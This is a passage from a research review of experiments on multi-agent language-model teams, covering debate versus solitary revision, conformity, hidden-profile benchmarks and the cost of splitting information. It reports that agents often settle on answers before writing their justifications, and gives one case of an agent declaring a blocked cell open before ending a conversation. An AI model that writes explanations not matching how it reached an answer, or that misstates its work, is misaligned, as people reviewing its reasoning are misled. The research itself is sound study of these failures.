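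In the solitary-revision control, agents received the same kind of revision prompt but no responses from peers. In the other control, they received reasons that agents had written for unrelated problems. If those reasons changed accuracy as much as debate did, the effect of debate could be due to the extra text rather than its relevance to the question. In all three conditions, the ten agents voted at the end.

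The questions came from two difficult sets: GSM-Hard, which has school mathematics problems with the numbers replaced by large, unusual ones, and MMLU-Hard, which has multiple-choice questions on physics, mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran each experiment three times, using 1,017 problems for Qwen on GSM-Hard and 100 in the other cases. Scores in the table are percentages of correct answers, and the last two columns give the average number of tokens per problem.

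| Task and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasons | Solitary revision | Tokens, debate | Tokens, solitary revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
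| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard compared with a single answer, but solitary revision did slightly better with less than a third as many tokens. In all six combinations of model and task, debate scored below solitary revision and used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The gap between debate and the better of the two controls was statistically significant for Qwen and Ministral on both tasks, but not for Llama on either.

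Showing agents reasoning about unrelated problems worked better than debate in five of the six rows. Bertalanič and Fortuna acknowledge that on GSM-Hard this reasoning may have helped by serving as worked examples of arithmetic. Even so, reading nine attempts at the problem it was solving helped Qwen less than reading nine attempts at other problems.

The paper attributes the failures of debate to three routes, and the highest figure it gives for each needs some care.

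In debates among Qwen agents on MMLU-Hard, 85.5 percent of final answers matched the most common answer of the previous round. This figure seems to include agents that already held the majority answer, although Bertalanič and Fortuna describe it as agents giving up their own reasoning. The paper's appendices on mixed teams and a reasoning model define the rate to include such agents. By the reported rates of change, about half of the Qwen agents entered the last round with a correct answer and kept it, so 85.5 percent cannot have switched. When the reasons came from unrelated questions, the rate was about 25 percent, which is what chance would produce with four options. Agreement within the team is a better measure of conformity here. It reached 90.1 percent after debate and 81.7 percent after solitary revision, while accuracy was six points lower after debate.

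Ministral agents that had a correct answer on GSM-Hard after round two lost it in round three 70.0 percent of the time. Agreement was lower after debate (42.3 percent) than after solitary revision (55.2 percent), so the agents did not all move to the majority's answer. Showing agents unrelated reasons lowered the team's score by 17 points relative to solitary revision, while debate lowered it by about 28, so much of the harm may have come from the longer context. In 100 of 300 trials, solitary revision succeeded and debate failed, and in 56 of those, most of the debating agents had been right in round one.

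In the same Ministral teams, at least one agent had the correct answer at the end of 53.0 percent of debates, but the vote chose it in only 20.7 percent, a gap of 32.3 points. This gap is not by itself evidence that debate did harm. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was larger after solitary revision than after debate for all three models (41.7 points against 24.3 for Llama). Disagreement can widen the gap because ten agents that give different answers to a four-option question are more likely to include a correct one by luck than ten that agree.

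Two of the three peak figures therefore come from one model on one task. The comparison with the controls is stronger evidence against debate, because it covers all six rows and doesn't depend on how the researchers classified each change of answer.

A limit on response length can look like a failure of reasoning. When Bertalanič and Fortuna capped each response at 350 tokens on MMLU-Hard, 82.2 percent of Ministral's final-round debate answers were unreadable because the agents ran out of space before stating them. Debate scored 26.3 points lower than solitary revision under this cap, but only 3.3 points lower with a cap of 1,024 tokens. The GSM-Hard experiments kept the 350-token cap, but fewer than 1 percent of answers there were unreadable.

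Bertalanič and Fortuna also found debate less accurate than solitary revision when they tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on 100 GSM-Hard problems. The model scored 58.6 percent after debate and 63.0 percent after solitary revision. Agreement after debate reached 96.5 percent, and no team changed its answer between the second and third rounds. In the comparisons with teams of the 7B model, debate led only once, by 61.7 to 60.0 percent on MMLU-Hard, when the model's answers were made more random. That lead could easily be chance.

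A single agent could sometimes match the teams with far fewer tokens. When Bertalanič and Fortuna gave one Qwen agent more space and told it to check its work, it scored 66.7 percent on MMLU-Hard using 619 tokens per question. The debating team scored six points lower and used 17,401. But the same instructions lowered Ministral's score on GSM-Hard from 24.7 to 18.7 percent, so they are not a general substitute for debate.

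### Whether a changed answer shows pressure or use of content

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' responses may be following the majority, responding to an argument, or giving a different answer on a second attempt. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, and the researchers analysed 1,040 on which the agents disagreed.

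After giving a first answer, each agent answered again under three separate conditions, starting from that same first answer each time. Agents changed their answers in 37.0 percent of cases when they saw nothing from the other agents, 46.9 percent when they saw only the others' answers, and 50.6 percent when they saw both the answers and the reasons. Most of the changes in an ordinary debate could therefore occur without any communication between agents.

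Hao and colleagues assigned each change to the first of these conditions in which it appeared. For the second and third categories, they counted only agents that switched to an answer a peer had given.

| First condition in which the agent changed | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peer information (1,923) | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers only (960) | 295 | 349 | 316 |
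| Peers' answers and reasons (487) | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Agents that reconsidered alone had the largest net gain, with 275 more corrections than new errors. Changes that agents made only after seeing their peers' answers had a net gain of 54, while changes they made only after also seeing their peers' reasons had a net loss of 20. Social pressure is a plausible explanation for the changes that required peers' answers, since these agents kept their original answers when reconsidering alone but changed them after seeing only their peers' answers. If so, the pressure slightly improved accuracy overall.

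Following other agents' answers can be sensible if those answers are usually right. When at least one peer had the correct answer, an agent with a wrong answer adopted it in 40.4 percent of cases after reading the full responses, while an agent with a correct answer adopted a wrong one in 32.1 percent. These rates are adjusted for how many peers supported the agent's first answer. GPT-4o therefore favoured correct answers to some extent. However, among agents that were wrong and kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 49.2 percent had no peer with the correct answer.

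The number of correct peers made a much larger difference. When Hao and colleagues set the answers of an agent's four peers, the agent was right 5.6 percent of the time with no correct peers, 14.0 percent with one, 61.2 percent with two and 89.2 percent with three.

What a peer says in support of a wrong answer also affects how often an agent adopts it. In a further test, one peer gave a wrong answer in one of four forms. Hao and colleagues chose cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so only the differences between forms are informative. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4 percent of cases when the peer only stated it, 64.8 percent when the peer asserted that it was correct, 78.2 percent when the peer added generic text that did nothing to solve the question, and 87.0 percent when the peer gave a plausible but false argument about the question.

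The generic text had a different effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which adopted the wrong answer less often after reading it (11.8 percent) than after a bare assertion (23.8 percent). For Qwen3-Plus, the generic text made almost no difference. But all three models were most likely to adopt the wrong answer when it came with a specific false argument. They responded to the content of the messages without reliably checking whether it was sound. The messages also differed in length, which may account for part of the effect.

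Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found that reasons had a similar influence on three small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They measured, in log-odds, how far a message moved an agent from its own answer towards a peer's. The peer's answer alone moved Qwen by 0.59, and the peer's reasons without the final-answer line moved it by 1.31. The reasons could still reveal the answer, so the second figure does not measure the effect of argument alone.

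The researchers also interrupted agents right after they read their peers' messages and made them answer before writing any reasons of their own. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer, 65.4 percent gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3 percent in solitary revision. The corresponding figures were 52.4 and 35.4 percent for Llama, and 48.5 and 12.6 percent for Gemma. In many cases, then, the agent settled on its answer before writing the explanation in the transcript. Developers therefore cannot take a careful-looking justification as evidence that the agent checked the peer's argument first.

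The apparent author of a message also affected how agents responded to it. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's response as the agent's own earlier one, without changing its wording, all three models moved towards it by 0.75 to 1.30 on the same scale. Saying that a peer had a strong record on similar questions had more influence than calling it a professor. Agents thus react to both the content of a message and its source, so neither "pressure" nor "persuasion" fully describes their behaviour.

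Harmful changes of answer are hard to prevent without also preventing useful ones. Hao and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, then gave the 20 percent most likely to do so a prompt that encouraged independence. In this group, changes from correct to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points and changes from wrong to correct fell by 2.1, while accuracy did not detectably change. Using the known correct answers to select agents at risk of abandoning a correct answer raised accuracy by 14.6 points in the highest-risk group, but a real system doesn't have those answers.

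Reading other agents' reasons made individual agents more accurate but again did not improve the vote. On the disputed questions, the average agent was right 42.2 percent of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.9 percent after reading full responses. Over all 4,900 questions, however, the vote scored 77.35 percent in both conditions, up from 76.22 percent before any revision. The full exchange used 57 percent more tokens than solitary revision, and the team's answer was right only with the full exchange on 107 questions and only with solitary revision on another 107.

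### Accuracy and wrong unanimity

Batra and colleagues measured how debate affects accuracy and how often all the agents agree on a wrong answer. They had three copies of a model answer questions on knowledge, moral judgment and safety. They then compared a vote on the first answers with three rounds of debate and with three rounds in which each copy revised its answers alone. Their comparisons cover questions with a reference answer, which for safety questions is often an expected behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request.

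Debate raised Qwen's accuracy from 88.0 percent in the initial vote to 89.2 percent, and raised Gemma's by the same 1.2 points. Llama's accuracy rose from 77.3 to 77.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Its accuracy rose from 73.9 to 78.1 percent on safety questions but fell from 75.7 to 71.6 percent on knowledge questions.

These figures exclude questions on which a program could not read at least one agent's answer. Unreadable answers were most common in the first round and counted as wrong, so including those questions would have raised debate's apparent gain to about three points. Part of that gain would have come from agents getting a second chance to format an answer.

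With each of the three models, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after solitary revision. The rate rose from 6.6 to 9.8 percent of questions with Qwen, from 11.8 to 19.2 percent with Llama, and by 3.6 percentage points with Gemma. After debate, Qwen's majority was wrong on 10.8 percent of questions, so about ten of every eleven errors were unanimous. A supervisor who reviewed only split votes would catch about one in eleven errors with Qwen and about one in seven with Llama.

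Debate mostly enlarged the initial majority. When the three agents began split two to one and ended in full agreement, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the model. When the initial majority was wrong, debate with either Qwen or Llama ended with all three agents on that same wrong answer 76 percent of the time. When the agents instead revised their answers alone, this happened 54 percent of the time with Qwen and 43 percent with Llama.

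More rounds did not restore disagreement. Batra and colleagues ran a subset of 600 questions for twelve rounds and examined those on which the agents initially disagreed. By the last round, 94 to 99 percent of the debating teams were unanimous, compared with about 36 percent of the teams whose agents revised alone. The three debaters were by then equivalent to little more than one independent vote, so their agreement gave a user almost no extra reason to trust the answer.

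### When debate corrects a wrong majority

Debate looks better when most of a team starts with a wrong answer for a reason the agents can discover by thinking further. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, created this situation by giving one, two or all three agents a false passage relevant to the question. The agents had no instructions to deceive and did not know that the passage might be false. The tasks covered commonsense reasoning, moral judgment and multi-step factual questions, and the models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

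The team was compared with a vote among three independent copies of the same model, with the passage shown to the same number of copies as agents in the team. This matters because a team with one misinformed agent can look robust simply by outvoting that agent.

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral judgment, it was worse by 7 to 12 percentage points with all three models, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded others that would have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate beat the vote by up to 24 points for GLM and GPT-OSS. For Llama, debate helped on moral judgment, but it helped on the factual questions only when all three agents were misinformed, and it was about 7 points worse than the vote on commonsense reasoning. Without misinformation, debate and the vote were nearly always indistinguishable.

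A majority vote gives the wrong answer when most voters share an error, so debate had more room to improve on voting in these cases. When all three agents had read the false passage, no better-informed peer could correct them. They may have noticed a contradiction in each other's reasons, or they may have benefited from answering several times, since each voter answered only once. The experiment therefore shows that debate can correct a misinformed majority, but not how much of the correction came from reading each other's responses.

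Becker and colleagues found more direct evidence that correct information has an advantage in discussion. On the commonsense task, one agent with a true passage gave the team 48 to 81 percent of the gain from three such agents, while one agent with a false passage caused only 25 to 28 percent of the loss from three. The difference was smaller on the factual questions, where GLM showed none. Uninformed agents who disagreed with the misinformed agent were no more likely to adopt its answer than the answer of any other peer who disagreed with them. The misinformed agent did harm mainly because it disagreed more often. A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy under voting, so a designer can reduce the problem without adding discussion.

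Logic puzzles can also show when a team escapes a wrong consensus, because a program can check each step of the reasoning. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which agents work out who is a truth-teller, a liar or a spy. They varied the team's size and composition, the speaking order, the number of rounds and whether agents could see one another's confidence. The agents' own reasoning ability and the team's diversity mattered most, while speaking order and visible confidence made little difference. Majorities tended to suppress independent corrections, but effective teams overturned wrong agreement, and sound reasoning was the best predictor of improvement.

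Two smaller results from Bertalanič and Fortuna are consistent with this. A team of five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62.0 percent on GSM-Hard after debate, well above either model's score in a team of its own. After solitary revision it scored 50.0 percent, barely more than the all-Ministral team's 48.3 percent. But the same mixture did worse with debate than with solitary revision on MMLU-Hard, as did a mixture of Qwen and Llama on both tasks. Each of these tests was a single run of 100 questions.

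On MMLU-Hard, ten copies of Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 86 percent by an initial vote, 87 percent after revising alone and 90 percent after debate. The agents rarely changed their answers, but on this task their changes corrected more errors than they introduced. On GSM-Hard, debate scored one point lower than the initial vote. The four-point gain on MMLU-Hard was four questions in 100, and debate used an average of 21,472 tokens per question, compared with 1,473 for a single agent that scored 85 percent.

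## Experiments in which each agent holds part of the information

In the debate experiments, a vote without discussion was hard to beat because every agent had the whole question. When each agent holds facts that the others lack, the agents need to communicate, because otherwise they can usually only guess, and a vote only combines their guesses. The experiments below test whether free chat is enough for agents to share their facts or whether they need rules for exchanging them. Most compare the team with a single agent that has all the facts.

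### Hidden profiles

In the 1980s, social psychologists designed a hard version of this problem, called a hidden profile, to study human groups. The facts that every member knows favour a wrong answer, and the members can find the right one only by combining the facts that each of them holds privately.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a benchmark of 65 such tasks called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents choose between evacuating people to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and that East Town has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. Each agent then has one private fact:

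- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The facts about the river and the dam together imply that the bridge will flood, and those about the truck and the fire imply that the tunnel is blocked. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by its driveway. No private fact rules out a destination by itself, so an agent may not see why its own fact is worth mentioning. The agents also don't know that they received different information.

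On three tasks of this kind, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 0.8 percent of the time before discussion and 23.3 percent afterwards, compared with 73.3 percent when each agent had all the facts from the start. Human groups improved from 12.5 to 38.5 percent, compared with 60.4 percent when each person had all the facts. Discussion closed about a third of the gap between partial and full information for GPT-4.1, and a little over half for people.

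Across all 65 tasks, 15 models from 2025 or earlier averaged 30.1 percent after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 percent. The best team, made of Gemini-2.5-Pro agents, reached 67.1 percent, 31 points below the same model with all the facts. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning ended 75 points below its score with all the facts, so a model that reasons well alone may still do badly in a team.

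GPT-4.1 wrote most of these tasks. Li and colleagues generated 200 candidates and kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when given all the facts and almost never solved when given only their own share. This filter ensures that the tasks require communication, but it also makes the scores weak evidence of how often teams fail when the shared facts are not misleading.

### Failing to share and failing to combine

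A team can fail a hidden profile because the agents never share their private facts, or because they can't combine the facts once shared. Li and colleagues tested which was responsible by putting everything each agent knew into its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 teams from 3.7 to 92.6 percent and of Gemini-2.5-Flash teams from 17.3 to 98.2 percent. The agents combined the facts easily once they had them, so the failure was in what Chu and Shen call selection, not utilization. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round helped less, raising accuracy to 24.1 and 71.3 percent, because it could summarise only what the others had already disclosed.

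Milder changes to free chat had smaller effects. On the three original tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that others might hold different information raised their score from 23.3 to 36.7 percent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 percent. Making one of the four agents argue against the others raised it to 49.2 percent, but the same change cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's score from 88.9 to 30.6 percent. These figures come from only three tasks, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but designers can't assume that a dissenting agent will help one model because it helped another.

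Li and colleagues also tested a short protocol that didn't require full disclosure. In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions. Its last column gives each model's free-chat score on a larger set of tasks.

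| Model | Free chat, 18 tasks | Short protocol, 18 tasks | Free chat, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7 | 80.0 | 32.1 (58 tasks) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17.3 | 72.7 | 55.0 (65 tasks) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 4.3 | 74.3 | 39.4 (65 tasks) |

All three models did far worse with free chat on the 18 tasks than on the larger set. Fifteen of the 18 were chosen at random, so they are unlikely to be that much harder, and the free-chat baseline may have run under less favourable settings. The protocol still beats the scores in the last column by 18 to 48 points.

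The limit of one or two facts suits tasks like the evacuation, where each agent has a single private fact. It could do harm if each agent held ten relevant facts, as in Chu and Shen's compatibility task, where a two-fact limit made agents omit information needed for the answer.

### A controller that directs the discussion

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, used HiddenBench to test a controller that decides what kind of contribution the team needs next. Each turn has four steps:

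1. Every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is.
2. A program measures the team's uncertainty and disagreement, the length of the transcript, and whether the last message added evidence or repeated old points. It also checks whether the team has become confident without new evidence.
3. The controller picks one of four instructions: challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact, or bring in evidence from an agent that has said little.
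4. A challenge or an explanation goes to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and a request for evidence goes to the one that has spoken least. That agent writes a message for everyone to read.

The agents vote when the discussion ends. The most accurate controller used fixed thresholds and no learning. It averaged 83 percent accuracy across 12 models, from the very small Qwen3-0.6B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while agents speaking in a fixed rotation averaged 26 percent.

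Those two averages probably cover different tasks. The controller's scores are all multiples of 1/45, so it probably ran on 45 tasks, while the rotation scores appear to come from all 65. Another comparison, of 15 models, seems to use the same 65 tasks for both and gives nearly the same gap, 84.3 versus 28.5 percent.

The second comparison leaves out the part of the system that uses the most computation. In the full version, the controller tries all four instructions before each turn and replaces its choice if another would have improved the discussion much more. With four agents, that takes at least 20 model calls for every message kept, because each trial needs one message and four updated reports. A statistical guarantee limits how far the controller's choice is likely to fall short of the best instruction on the system's own measure of a good discussion, but it doesn't cover whether the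 answer is right. On the 12 models tested both ways, the fixed-threshold controller averaged about 83 percent with these trials and 82 percent without them.

Asking agents for evidence that rules options out may account for much of the gain that Babu and colleagues credit to adapting the discussion as it unfolds. Every message in their method followed an instruction to share relevant evidence and state clearly whether it ruled out an option. A fixed rotation could include the same instruction without a controller. When the researchers varied only the choice of speaker, their method did slightly better than a rotation on one internal measure and slightly worse on another. Removing any one of the four kinds of instruction lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points on average.

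The controlled teams scored 84.3 percent, compared with 73.1 percent for single agents that had all the facts. The single agents answered without discussion and used far less computation, so this comparison doesn't show that dividing facts is an advantage. On generated travel-planning tasks, agents with all the facts scored 36.6 percent, while teams with divided facts scored 49.8 percent with a fixed rotation and 65.4 percent with the fixed-threshold controller.

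### The collaboration tax

Hidden profiles are built to mislead. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much two agents lose by having to communicate on ordinary puzzles that one agent can usually solve. For a model M and a task T, they define

tax(M, T) = score of one agent with all the facts − score of two copies with the facts split between them.

The definition builds on *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), in which Davidson and colleagues compared one agent that saw a whole maze with two copies that each saw half. According to Sun and colleagues, having a stronger model start the exchange recovered most of the performance lost by splitting the maze.

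Sun and colleagues used 32 tasks: 11 spatial puzzles such as mazes, 11 relational ones such as questions about a family tree, and 10 constraint problems such as scheduling meetings. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and ran each one 50 times on every task in each condition. The single agent could review its answer once. The two agents could exchange messages up to 50 times, and either could end the conversation sooner.

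In a maze task, for example, each agent sees about half the cells of a 7 × 7 grid, and together the two agents see all of it. The score is the number of valid moves before the first mistake, divided by the length of the shortest route. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first agent proposed moving right from (0,0) to (0,1) and asked what its partner could see. The partner repeated the move without answering. The first agent agreed and asked again, and the partner ended the conversation. The pair had made one valid move and scored 0.083, which corresponds to one move on a 12-move route. If every agent working alone had solved the maze, scoring 1, and every pair had stopped this early, the tax would have been 1 − 0.083 = 0.917.

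The actual averages were much less extreme. They also cover a condition in which one agent received both partial views and had to merge them alone.

| Task family | One agent, merged facts | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.322 |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 0.200 |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 0.129 |

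A single agent's performance fell by at most 0.05 when it had to merge two partial views. Most of the loss, between 80 and 86 percent in each family, appeared only when two agents had to merge the views through conversation. About 4 percent of conversations reached the limit of 50 exchanges, and leaving them out hardly changed the result.

On average, pairs scored 28 percent lower than a single agent, and pairs of the weakest models scored about half as much. GPT-5's score fell only slightly, from 0.994 alone to 0.932 as a pair. Sun and colleagues conclude that the loss shrinks steadily as models become more capable, but their chart appears to rank models by average loss rather than by a separate measure of capability.

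The tax can be negative, because a single agent doesn't always make the best use of the facts it has. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both scored higher as pairs than alone on the constraint problems. The pairs also had many more chances to rework an answer than the single agent, which got one review. The tax was therefore positive in other cases even though the pairs had more computation.

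Pairs that combined a strong model with a weak one scored higher than the average of the two same-model pairs, but lower than two copies of the stronger model. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.352 and two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.932, which average 0.642. A mixed pair scored 0.756 when GPT-4.1-nano went first and 0.706 when GPT-5 did. Two other strong models showed a similar pattern when paired with GPT-4.1-nano.

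### Where conversations break down

Sun and colleagues had a model describe what went wrong in 700 failed conversations, then sorted the descriptions into four stages at which an exchange can fail:

1. An agent makes a claim that neither view supports. In a street-map puzzle, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent listed eight walls from its own grid but swapped rows and columns, which put six of them in the wrong place. The pair then planned a route around walls that did not exist.
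2. Neither agent asks for a missing fact. Two GPT-4o-mini agents with six clues each to a logic puzzle took turns announcing clues, never asked a specific question, and filled in one of 12 cells correctly.
3. The agents commit to an answer without writing down what their two views imply together, as in the maze that ended after one move.
4. Nobody reworks the answer before accepting it. One DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent drew a combined map with a wall at (3,4), proposed a route through that cell, described it as open, and ended the conversation in the same message.

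A judge model then checked every conversation for each of these steps. Two thirds of the failed conversations lacked at least two of the steps, and about 13 percent contained all of them. To test the judge, four human experts labelled 100 conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement with the experts' majority label was between 0.67 and 0.73 for the first three steps and 0.51 for rechecking.

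A missing step may still be a symptom of failure rather than its cause, since agents that have misunderstood the puzzle would struggle to write a good combined summary. To test this, Sun and colleagues added four rules to the agents' instructions. Each agent had to cite the source of every quantitative claim, ask a specific question in its second message, and summarize both views before proposing an answer. Its partner then had to redo the calculation before either could end the conversation. The rules constrain what agents write and when, but only the agents themselves enforce them.

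With all four rules, pairs recovered 38 percent of the tax (95 percent confidence interval about 24 to 52 percent), and scores rose by 0.079. However, the paper's comparison of conversation lengths, which covers 31 of the tasks, reports average scores of 0.402 without the rules and 0.439 with them, a rise of only 0.037. The benefit may therefore be about half as large as the main result suggests. With the rules, conversations averaged 15.9 turns instead of 18.2 but contained 43 percent more characters.

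Leaving out one rule at a time gives some idea of which ones matter. Recovery fell from 38 to 10 percent without rechecking, to 18 percent without the question, to 28 percent without sources and to 36 percent without the summary. The margins of error are wide, but the small effect of removing the summary is notable because, in ordinary conversations, a combined summary was the best single predictor of a small loss. Agents may write good summaries mainly when the conversation is already going well, in which case requiring one will not help much.

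### Asking for facts or volunteering them

In Chu and Shen's lookup problem, asking first meant that the sender didn't have to guess which fact its partner needed. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, compared asking for information with volunteering it in a game for two agents on opposite sides of a table. The agents must put each object into one of four corner bins. Each agent can reach only two of the bins and knows only some of the rules, such as "these two objects go in the same bin". On each turn, an agent either moves an object, asks a question or shares a rule, so it can't move an object on a turn when it talks.

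The researchers trained small models on example games under four conditions. Agents could only volunteer rules, only ask questions and answer them, do both, or not communicate at all. The table gives the percentage of 300 new games that each pair completed, with a margin of error of up to about three points.

| Model | Volunteer only | Ask and answer only | Both | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, with written reasoning | 26.0 | 52.3 | 29.7 | 33.3 |
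| Llama-3.1-8B, with written reasoning | 37.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with written reasoning | 17.0 | 39.3 | 44.7 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, without | 9.3 | 17.7 | 13.7 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without | 26.0 | 33.7 | 27.3 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without | 8.0 | 14.0 | 27.0 | 34.7 |

Agents that could only ask for information did better than agents that could only volunteer it in all six rows. Much of what agents volunteered was useless. In games with Llama-3.1-8B, 79 percent of the rules they shared were redundant when they could only volunteer, and 60 percent were redundant when they could do both. Qwen did better when agents could do both than when they could only ask, but the Llama models did worse or no better, so limiting how they volunteered information did little harm or even helped.

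The Llama pairs that neither communicated nor wrote out their reasoning had by far the highest scores, even though neither agent had enough rules to work out the solution. They kept trying placements, and Peng and colleagues suggest that they had memorised likely patterns of moves. Agents can therefore sometimes succeed without communicating if they can gather information by trial and error.

In a separate test, 30 people played with agents based on Llama-3.1-8B. A program checked each agent's proposed moves against the rules that agent knew. Pairs completed 92 percent of games when the agent could ask for and volunteer information and 91 percent when it was silent, in about the same number of steps. But the silent agent had almost twice as many placements rejected (3.64 per game against 1.92), and people found its behaviour more confusing. A rejected placement uses up one move in this game,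 but a wrong attempt could do much more harm if it sent a payment or deleted a file.

### Teams of up to 100 agents

Larger teams have to share more facts among their agents. On HiddenBench, GPT-4.1 scored 51.4 percent in teams of three and 2.3 percent in teams of seven. The teams of three and seven worked on different tasks, with only five for the teams of seven, so team size may not explain the whole drop.

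*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents on 30 computing problems. In the simplest kind, such as finding the largest number when each agent has its own list, one agent can collect a result from each of the others. In the next kind, such as computing running totals, each agent depends mainly on its neighbours. The hardest problems, such as sorting all the numbers into one list, may require information from any agent to reach any other. Agents decide what to send and to whom, and every agent must submit the complete answer.

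DeepSeek-V3.1 agents submitted correct answers 36.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.9 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2 percent for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. DeepSeek's rate was 62 percent on the simplest problems and 12 percent on the hardest. It stayed above 40 percent on the simplest problems in teams of 100, but no agent solved any of the hardest problems in teams of 50 or more. Each combination of model, problem, team size and communication method ran only once.

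The total amount of data grows with the team, so a larger team also faces a larger problem. Liu and colleagues therefore gave all the data to one agent and measured the share of its success rate that the team lost:

loss = 1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate).

Loss is the drop in success rate from a single agent to a team, as a percentage of the single agent's rate, so a drop from 80 percent to 40 percent is a 50 percent loss. With GPT-OSS-120B, pairs lost between 15 and 49 percent, depending on the kind of problem, and teams of 50 lost between 80 and 100 percent on the two harder kinds. Agents in larger teams also exchanged messages with a smaller share of their teammates.

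Liu and colleagues conclude that agents exchange enough facts but fail to combine them, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. The main evidence Liu and colleagues give is a score for partly correct answers. On the simplest problems, 88 percent of DeepSeek's answers were close to correct and 62 percent were exactly correct. But a close answer doesn't show how many facts an agent received. An agent that received only nine of ten subtotals may submit nearly the same total as one that received all ten but made a small mistake adding them.

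The evidence from the hardest problems has a similar weakness. Teams of 50 or more scored between 8 and 16 percent for partial correctness, which for sorting depends on the longest sequence of numbers in the right order, whether or not they are adjacent. A randomly ordered list of 400 numbers typically contains an ascending sequence of about 35, so an agent that had sorted nothing would score about 9 percent. To distinguish failures to exchange information from failures to combine it, an experiment would have to record which facts reached each agent, or give every agent all the facts, as Li and colleagues did.

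The findings from the two benchmarks could still both hold for their own tasks. Combining four sentences about a bridge and a tunnel takes little computation, but sorting the numbers held by 50 agents takes a great deal, even for an agent that has received them all.

### How closely the puzzles resemble divided work

Sun and colleagues chose puzzles that one agent can solve so that failures of conversation would not be confused with difficulty in reasoning. A designer who can give one agent all the facts of such a puzzle should normally do so. But companies also divide information between agents for reasons such as access rights or a body of documents too large for one context. When no single agent can have all the information, comparing free chat with a protocol is more useful to the designer than measuring the tax.

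Real teams also tend to know more about one another than these agents did. A designer can tell an agent that its partner maintains the payment code, so the agent knows where to ask about a failed payment. HiddenBench omits such knowledge by design. GPT-4.1 did better when it was told that others might have different facts, which suggests that this omission makes the benchmark harder than many jobs.

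Real work is probably also harder than a puzzle because the facts can change while agents talk, some may be wrong, and often no program can check the answer. Sun and colleagues argue that their four stages apply to programming as well. An agent may refer to a function that does not exist, assume what a partner's code returns without asking, start editing before the two have agreed how their changes fit together, or approve a change because its description sounds confident. They have not yet measured how often these failures occur in shared programming work or which causes the most errors.

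## Experiments on who reads whose work, and when

When agents hold different facts, some of them have to read what others write, but a designer can still choose which agents read each other's work and whether they do so before or after producing their own. Every extra message lengthens the text an agent has to process, so these choices affect how much computation a run takes even when they don't affect its accuracy.

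### Sparse debate

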